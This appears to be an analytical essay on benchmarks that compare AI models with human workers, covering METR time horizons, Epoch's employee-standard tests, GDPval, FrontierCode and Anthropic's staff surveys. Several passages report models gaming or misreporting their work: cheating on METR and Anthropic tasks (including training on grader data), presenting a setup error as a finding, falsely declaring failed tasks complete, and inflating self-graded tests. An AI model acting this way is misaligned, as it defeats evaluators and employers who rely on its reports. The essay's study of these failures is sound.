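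The new test is worse than the old one for comparing AI with engineers. Hume kept the puzzles because Opus 4.5 did badly on them, so its low rank is not a fair estimate of how it compares with engineers at work. If a later model passes, that will show it can handle unfamiliar puzzles, but the puzzles resemble the job less than the old test did.

At least one other Anthropic team has stopped giving coding tests. Rieseberg (2026) writes in *Hunger beats tenure* that the coding interview used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on the team. Rieseberg dropped it in October 2026 because Claude is now better at such exercises and the most effective employees succeed regardless of how well they do on them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also find that the company's hiring managers put more weight than before on autonomy and judgment,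 relative to technical expertise. Both qualities are hard to score in a two-hour test, whether a person or an AI is taking it.

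## How long a task takes a skilled professional: METR's measure

Anthropic's hiring test ranks an AI only among the people who took it, so a model that narrowly beats them all gets the same rank as one that beats them easily. For its time horizon, METR instead measures each task by how long it takes skilled professionals, from a second to many hours, then gives AI models the same tasks.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this measure using about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, with the goal of a thirtyfold improvement, takes 8 hours.

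### From success rates to a time horizon

A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. (This kind of average gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does.) Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as either a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

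Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length t, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With log2, the difference in brackets is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. METR uses natural logarithms instead, which changes only the value of b.

Take an invented model with a horizon of two hours and a b of 0.6:

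| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 36 seconds | 99% |

A 50% chance means even odds, and an 80% chance means odds of four to one. With this b, halving a task's length multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so it takes 2.3 halvings to get to four to one:

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b) = 120 minutes × 2^(−2.31) = 24 minutes

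Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the difference was about tenfold. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who cannot easily check the work.

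The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes partly from how the curve is fitted. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon, the headline number, would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

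A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so giving it more attempts would help with only some of its failures. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

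### The people behind the hours

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They had human times for 148 of the 169 tasks and estimated times for the other 21. The professionals had an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Excluding the very short tasks, these professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts. Because METR averages only the times of successful attempts, a "four-hour task" is one that took about four hours for the people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the tasks would then count as longer.

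A time horizon depends on which people were timed, even though it doesn't measure the share of professionals an AI would beat. If METR had timed recent graduates who took twice as long on everything, each task would count as twice as long and every model's horizon would double. The rate of growth would stay the same because all the horizons would increase by the same factor.

The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, it changed by less than 10% under every variation, while a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Kwa and colleagues are also more confident in the trend than in the horizon of any one model. This makes the measure more reliable for estimating how fast AI is improving than for predicting when it will match a particular kind of engineer.

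### Contractors and maintainers

The people METR times get much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and know little or nothing else about the project. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that someone who does similar work in their regular job would probably be faster. But five years of experience would put most engineers above entry level. METR's reference group thus has the skill of a mid-level or senior engineer but knows as little about the project as someone on their first day, which matches no single grade on the job ladder.

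Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real issues from METR's own code to measure how much context matters. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintain the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

If that ratio applied everywhere, Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 contractor hours would equal 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time, and its 80% horizon would equal only 4 to 14 minutes. A manager who takes "12-hour tasks" to mean a day and a half of an established employee's work would expect far too much of the AI.

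The ratio also affects forecast dates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, horizons take 10 months to grow fivefold and 18 months to grow eighteenfold. AI would therefore reach any given horizon 10 to 18 months later if tasks were timed with maintainers instead of contractors.

On longer tasks the delay may well be shorter. Suppose an outsider needs one hour to learn the code and then works as fast as a maintainer. A 10-minute fix takes the outsider seven times as long, but an eight-hour task takes only nine hours. Kwa and colleagues got a result that fits this pattern when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Its task times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. With those times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared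 with 143 days for recent models on METR's own tasks. This is probably because the estimates were furthest below contractors' actual times on the easiest tasks, which made older models look weaker and progress look faster.

So if tasks are measured by how long they take maintainers, AI may start from a lower level but improve faster. But a maintainer's knowledge of colleagues and priorities probably matters more on long, vague assignments, and METR's tasks come with clear instructions. Multiplying these horizons by a single factor won't convert them into the work of a junior or senior employee, although Ryan Greenblatt does try to convert them to tasks inside AI companies in his forecasts.

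Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as their main milestone partly because new hires often start to be useful after about a month. An AI that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn a company's context as they do. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching this milestone, while the faster 2024–2025 trend gave 2027 or even late 2026.

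### How METR ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people successfully on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, 5 hours 20 minutes.

On January 14, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might be faster. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), published on March 5, calls the forecast much too low and withdraws it.

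Cotra treated the 12-hour estimate as rough because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't for its estimate, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had done certain very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Given this evidence, and with ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

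By this point a handful of tasks could change the result greatly. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine learning problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than labeled. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of the size of the effect.

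METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on so many tasks that its horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. Metavert gives 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

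Longer tasks would help, but Cotra doubts that the idea of a time horizon makes sense for projects of many weeks. One person usually has to fix a bug from start to finish, because each step depends on the last. A year-long software project is easier to split among several people, and may be little more than a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, teams of AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size, and their measured horizon would rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra doesn't expect projects to split up quite this easily, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

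### Estimates in November 2026

On November 20, METR published new results, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's original range and well below her revised guess, although the comparison is loose because the tasks are new. At the same pace, the one-month horizon would arrive around mid-2027, two years before the central date in the 2025 paper.

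Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, however. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent pace, because the recent growth was all above that easier range. Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from about one hour to more than five, doubling about every 3.7 months.

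The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of the job at METR, so the week-long horizon gives little idea of how soon an AI could take over from one of its researchers.

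METR acknowledges these limits. The full title of the November report says that the abilities it covers "are getting harder to measure". In March, METR named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and called human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for a model.

Some AI companies now publish figures for their own work, and these are far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and it looks too high. If the 50% horizon is about 40 hours and the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as in earlier models, the 80% horizon would be 4 to 10 hours and the gap would be a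 factor of 20 to 50. Context could explain much of that gap, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The rest may arise because real work has vaguer goals and no automatic scoring.

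## Real work graded by the standard expected of an employee

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tests models on work its own staff do and holds the results to the standard it expects of an employee. In November 2026 it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Those two were then the top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Fable 5.2 had just set the index's record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

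### Epoch's tasks and its standard

Epoch had run a similar test in October with slightly older models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. The six models each got their own workspace and Google account, along with about as much context as a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

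*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) grades AI models' work against a rubric, a list of what Epoch looks for when an employee does the task. The score is the share of rubric items the work meets, and Epoch would be content to automate a task if a model scored 100% on it. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A score of 65% is still a failure. Epoch would have rejected any of this work, or sent it back for changes, if a person had submitted it. The score also does not mean that the models were 65% of the way to automating the tasks, because they may have met mostly the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

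In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Many new researchers would set the limit too low, but presenting the missing answers as a finding is more serious because it puts a false result into the report, and a manager who read only the report might not notice.

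Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it crammed so much information into a chart that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. In general, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Models with freely downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined work.

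Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its successor therefore scored eight points higher but did not reach the employee standard.

Epoch found one task that AI could take over, a basic chart-making task. It dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, its average score will understate how fast AI is improving.

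The test is small. Epoch also both set the standard and applied it, and a less demanding employer might have accepted some of the same work. Like the result of Nilsson's employment test, the score depends on what counts as acceptable, and it doesn't show how the models rank among people. A new hire with one attempt and nobody to ask would probably also fall short of 100% on some of these tasks. Epoch's result is good evidence that the models could not do these tasks unsupervised, but weaker evidence that their work was worse than a new hire's first drafts.

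The idea grew out of an article for Epoch AI in which Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to get AI agents to do his job. They failed every task he gave them. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

### Three other ways to judge finished work

Other organizations also judge finished work, but with different rules about what counts as success.

| Test | Human comparison | The AI succeeds if | Best results |
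|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's version of the same work | Judges prefer its version or call a tie | 74% in February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | The version a freelancer delivered | Judges rate its version at least as good | 2.5% at release, 16.1% in July 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | None; maintainers write the criteria | It meets every criterion that would block a merge | 45.5% at launch in October 2026, 49.1% in November |

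OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. According to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer, and in another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average.

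At least two experts compare the AI's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which. In February 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of the comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Today's models would probably do better.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. Each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours on the site. The Decoder reports that the projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Most of the projects involve pictures, video, sound or 3D models. One of them, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took 60 hours.

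In the original study, three judges acted as reasonable clients and compared the AI's work with a freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they rated the AI's work at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder. Both figures are about twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%.

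Some of that increase may come from better software around the models. The first tests gave each model only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety says it paired the newer models with stronger tools. But an earlier round of upgrades and a much longer time limit had not helped much, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% with them.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index define success in almost the same way, but their top scores in February 2026 were 74% and 4%, so most of the gap must come from differences in the work being tested. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and models were much weaker with images and video than with text. The models also couldn't use programs such as Photoshop, which did not run on the test system. Even if AI roughly "matches professionals" at writing reports,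 it could still be far worse than them at animation.

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tests whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept a proposed change to its code. For the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, recruited more than 20 maintainers to write tasks from their own projects and define what they would accept. Each maintainer spent over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score on the remaining criteria.

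Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and added 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria cover things the instructions leave out but a colleague would expect. If a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the AI should fix both. It should also reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions, and write tests that would catch a mistake.

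Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 put the newer model at 49.1%. This does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes. The average score is the share of changes that pass every blocker multiplied by the average score of those that pass:

score = pass rate × average score of passing changes

If passing changes earn 80% on average, a score of 49.1% implies a pass rate of 0.491 / 0.80, or about 61%. The pass rate can't be lower than the score, so at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's changes had no blocking fault.

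The standard may also be stricter than the one human contributors faced. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the original. In one case, an automated check found a security hole in the original change. Some of the human code that maintainers merged would presumably fail FrontierCode 2.0.

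### Why flawed work can win a comparison

The better of two reports may still be unusable, so a judge who only picks the better one doesn't tell an employer whether it is good enough to send to a customer.

Suppose that a piece of work has ten requirements, and an AI meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets all ten is:

0.90^10 = 0.35

This AI would score 90% with a grader who gives partial credit, but an employer who needs all ten requirements met would accept only 35% of its work.

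Now suppose a human professional does the same work and also meets each requirement 90% of the time. Judges prefer whichever version meets more requirements and call a tie if the numbers are equal. The AI is exactly as good as the professional, but it wins or ties 66% of the comparisons, because ties count in its favor. If the AI gets a little better, the results look like this:

| AI's chance of meeting each requirement | Wins or ties against the professional | Meets all ten requirements |
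|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 82% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

If the AI met each requirement 95% of the time, it would win or tie more than 80% of comparisons, but the employer would still have to send back 40% of its work.

In this example the professional's first drafts also fail 65% of the time, but the professional could still hold down the job because employees get to revise their work. If a colleague points out whatever is missing and the professional fixes each fault 90% of the time, the work meets each requirement 99% of the time and passes 90% of the time. An AI could revise its work too, but Epoch's test allowed only one attempt. In ordinary use somebody would have to find the faults first, and that person's time is part of what an employer hopes to save.

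Real requirements are not independent, because an AI that misunderstands an assignment may miss six of them at once. For the same average score, more of its work passes when its failures are concentrated in fewer pieces. In the extreme case, where it either meets all ten requirements or misses all ten, 90% would pass instead of 35%. Most real work is probably somewhere in between, so we can't calculate a pass rate from an average rubric score without knowing how the failures are distributed. For example, Epoch's 65% average was compatible with every piece of work failing.

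GDPval's tasks are also easier than the same work would be in a job. The instructions contain everything the AI needs apart from what it can find on the web, so it doesn't have to question a client or search a messy shared drive. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the judges choose, including whether they think like a paying customer or go by superficial features. If a judge doesn't check the arithmetic, a quote with the wrong price could win a comparison because its layout is neat.

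Models can make the faults harder to find by reporting that a failed task is complete. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, tests whether AI agents can finish workflows that run across several applications. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a task as done only if every check passes, and uses partial credit only for diagnosis. In one analysis, Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Those models are several generations old, so the rates may have changed. An employer can cope with a junior engineer who often gets stuck but says so. When an agent wrongly reports success, someone has to check all of its work, including the parts that are correct.

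Even so, an AI that fails the employee standard can save a lot of labor. Take a task that would occupy a professional for seven hours, the GDPval average. Suppose that checking the AI's version takes one hour, that 65% of versions need repair, and that a repair takes two hours:

1 + 0.65 × 2 = 2.3 hours

The professional's time falls by two-thirds, although the AI can't do the task alone. Brand and Burnham expect something similar if models reach top scores on such benchmarks. People would spend more of their day planning, delegating and checking, and the AI would be an assistant instead of a drop-in replacement.

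When a project must meet many requirements to be accepted, steady improvement in the underlying skill can leave the automation rate almost unchanged for years and then raise it suddenly. If each freelance project had ten independent requirements, the automation rate would rise from 2.5% to 16.1% if the chance of meeting each requirement rose from about 69% to 83%. An increase from 90% to 99% per requirement would raise the rate from 35% to 90%. A forecaster who saw only the share of accepted projects might therefore be too pessimistic early on, while one who saw only partial credit might expect automation too soon.

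Something similar may have happened between versions of FrontierCode. On version 1.1, Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3 by 54.6% to 44.2%. On version 2.0, which has bigger tasks and more blockers, it led by 45.5% to 17.7%. More requirements tend to magnify small differences in reliability, though Kimi K3 may simply be worse at large changes. In Cognition's results, the model SWE-2 also fell behind Gemini 4 Argon on the new version after leading it on the old one.

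### The uneven skill profile

The ten requirements above were all equally hard for the AI. Real models have an uneven skill profile, meaning that they are far above human professionals at some parts of a job and far below them at others. Suppose an AI meets eight of the ten requirements 99% of the time and the other two only 60% of the time. Its average is about 91%, slightly better than before, but it meets all ten in only 33% of cases:

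0.99^8 × 0.60^2 = 0.33

Making the AI perfect at the eight easy requirements would raise the share of its work that passes to just 36%. If it instead improved from 60% to 80% on each of the two hard ones, 59% of its work would pass.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the work of an applied scientist who builds AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked, and then builds an agent that the benchmark tests on new data. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, had the best overall score, 59%, but its scores varied widely within this one job. It scored 82% when the agent had to check suppliers' invoices, 54% when it had to find policy violations in documents, and 24% when it had to help a bank's customers. Each test case counts only the worst result from three separately built agents, so the scores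 are strict.

The results also depended on whether the model had to test its own work. In Srivastava and colleagues' own software, Opus 5 scored 97% on the invoices when it just built the agent, but 26% when it also had to write tests and use them to improve the agent. Models were poor at writing these tests. In 65% of builds, they scored nearly perfectly on their own tests but much worse on the real ones. As Claude Opus 4.8 revised its work, the grades it gave itself rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while its real score rose by 3.2.

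AI performance is also uneven across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields including law, chip design and biology. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it "bad at software engineering" in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model to work alongside its programmers.

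Any overall ranking also depends on which fields the designers include. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and leave out government and real estate because they want to measure the fields where frontier models will matter most. Both choices are reasonable, but the same models can rank differently under each.

AI's weak spots are sometimes unexpected. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which AI had lower average success rates on legal and IT work than on text-based tasks in construction and maintenance. Lawyers generally train for longer than maintenance workers, but this doesn't explain much of the difference because the study tested only the paperwork of the manual jobs.

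Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important areas. Mollick says these gaps are harder to describe than they used to be because they no longer come from simple errors or hallucinations. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch showed a gap of this kind. The model could run the experiment and write up the results, but it didn't identify its own setup as the cause of the most striking result.

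A single percentile doesn't show any of this. Suppose an AI is at the 95th percentile of a company's engineers on eight skills and at the 10th percentile on two. Its average is the 78th percentile. A human engineer at the 78th percentile overall is usually at least competent at everything the job needs, because these skills tend to be correlated in people, but the AI would fail whenever a project needed either of its weak skills. So Anthropic's list of Claude's weaknesses relative to an entry-level hire is more useful than an overall rank would be.

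The company could give the AI the eight parts it does well and have a person do the other two. That might be very profitable, but it means redesigning the job, so the AI would not be a drop-in replacement for the engineer. To forecast when it will be, we need to know how fast it is improving at the two weak skills, because its average across all ten could rise for a year without changing the forecast much.

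## Could Claude replace an entry-level researcher? Anthropic's staff surveys

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about five new Claude models. Each time, it asked in some form whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. This question covers a whole job, whereas Epoch tested models on separate pieces of its staff's work.

### The threshold

Anthropic surveyed its staff because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which names abilities that would make a model more dangerous and the safeguards Anthropic must have in place once a model has them. One such ability, the AI R&D-4 threshold, was doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries that AI that can do AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risks no longer keep up. It also treats this ability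 as an early sign that models could do other kinds of research with little supervision.

The words "remote-only" make the comparison fairer to an AI, since a remote employee also works entirely through a computer, but the standard is still demanding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, explains that doing most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks would not meet this standard. Anthropic expects a junior researcher to investigate problems, work with colleagues and make steady progress for weeks without much direction.

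Anthropic's entry-level researchers are also highly selected, so an AI as good as the average junior researcher elsewhere could still fail to replace one. But the AI would only have to do the job acceptably, as in Nilsson's employment test.

If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to protect it from theft to a set standard, as it had done for its leading models since May 2025. It also had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue harmful goals of its own. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such reports for all clearly more capable frontier models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. By 2026, a "yes" would have required Anthropic to do little more than it already did, so the company had less reason to prefer a "no", although a "yes" would still have required it to announce that its AI could do its researchers' jobs.

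### Why the automated tests stopped settling the question

Anthropic had two sets of automated tests for the threshold. In one, the model improves machine learning code or solves a similar programming problem, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language. The other contains small versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on. An entry-level researcher should be able to do most of these projects, so a model that can't do them can't do the job.

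A model that passes the tests might still be unable to do the job. The tests could therefore show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had crossed it, so they were useful only as long as models failed them.

| Model | Research projects (cutoff 0.6) | Speeding up the training of a small model (cutoff 4×) | Hard compiler tests (cutoff 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.355 | 3.0× | 9% |
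| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.514 | 5.5× | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.604 | 16.5× | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.612 | 34× | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.65 | 52× | 77% |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the model scored well below the cutoffs on most of the tests in May 2025. Six months later, Opus 4.5 had reached most of those cutoffs, though only barely on the research projects. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, had passed everything except the compiler test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview still lists the scores, but only for comparison with earlier models.

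Most of the tests set a standard equivalent to four to eight hours of an expert's work, and a few went up to 40 hours. Anthropic describes them as the kind of short subtask a junior researcher might face every day. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on them. In one case, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

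Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 also gives direct evidence that passing the tests was not enough. It reports that the model failed a significant number of real research tasks inside the company that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic said it might build longer tests but expected to rely more on expert judgment, so the staff surveys became its main evidence.

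### Five surveys

In the first three surveys, participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research, took notes, and estimated how much more productive it made them. Anthropic then asked whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. For Opus 4.6, it instead asked whether the model would probably be a drop-in replacement for an L4 (Anthropic's entry-level grade), given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it.

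| Model | Date | Staff surveyed | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | None said it could automate a junior researcher |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | None |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy Claude users | None, but 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | At first, 2 said "already", 3 "likely within three months" and 11 "unlikely"; Anthropic then questioned the first five again and reported that none thought it met the threshold |
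| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1 said "already"; 4 gave it a 50% chance with three months of added tooling |

The four answers about Opus 4 were very weak evidence by themselves. Even if 53% of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes, four people chosen at random would all have said no about 5% of the time:

0.47^4 = 0.05

This hardly mattered in May 2025, because the model was failing most of the tests anyway. The seven answers in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* are slightly stronger evidence, and the 18 for Opus 4.5 are stronger still. By the same calculation, 18 "no" answers would be surprising if more than about 15% of the staff thought the answer was yes. Anthropic didn't choose participants at random, though, so these figures are only a rough guide.

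The number of people who said yes rose from none of 18 in November to five of 16 in February. Most of this change probably came from the new question and the new group of people. In February, people could say yes to a model that was not yet good enough if they expected better tools to make up the difference. None of them rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as bigger than the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, after which nobody had said yes.

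Anthropic deliberately changed whom it surveyed. The November participants came mainly from the 30 staff who used Claude Code the most, and their jobs might be unusually easy to automate. In February, Anthropic included people from infrastructure and maintenance, though it acknowledged that people who seldom use a model will find it hard to judge what it can do.

The first answers then hardly changed between models, with five of 16 positive (31%) for Opus 4.6 and five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking leap over Opus 4.6. Staff may have raised their standards as they became more familiar with Claude's faults. But two or three different answers would have produced a clear rise, so surveys this small are of little use for measuring progress from one model to the next.

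### How many yeses should count

Anthropic's rule for its first surveys was to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. After the Opus 4.5 survey, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that a model could meet both conditions and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of employees thought a model could automate a junior researcher, that would be a lot of evidence for a substantial chance that it could.

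A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose that before the survey there is a 10% chance that the model can do the job. If it can, half of the staff will say so, and if it can't, 5% will say yes by mistake. Anthropic asks 16 people and four say yes. That is well under half, so the rule is satisfied. But this result is 4.5 times as likely if the model can do the job as if it can't:

(0.50^4 × 0.50^12) / (0.05^4 × 0.95^12) = 4.5

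The chance that the model is over the threshold rises from 10% to about 33%.

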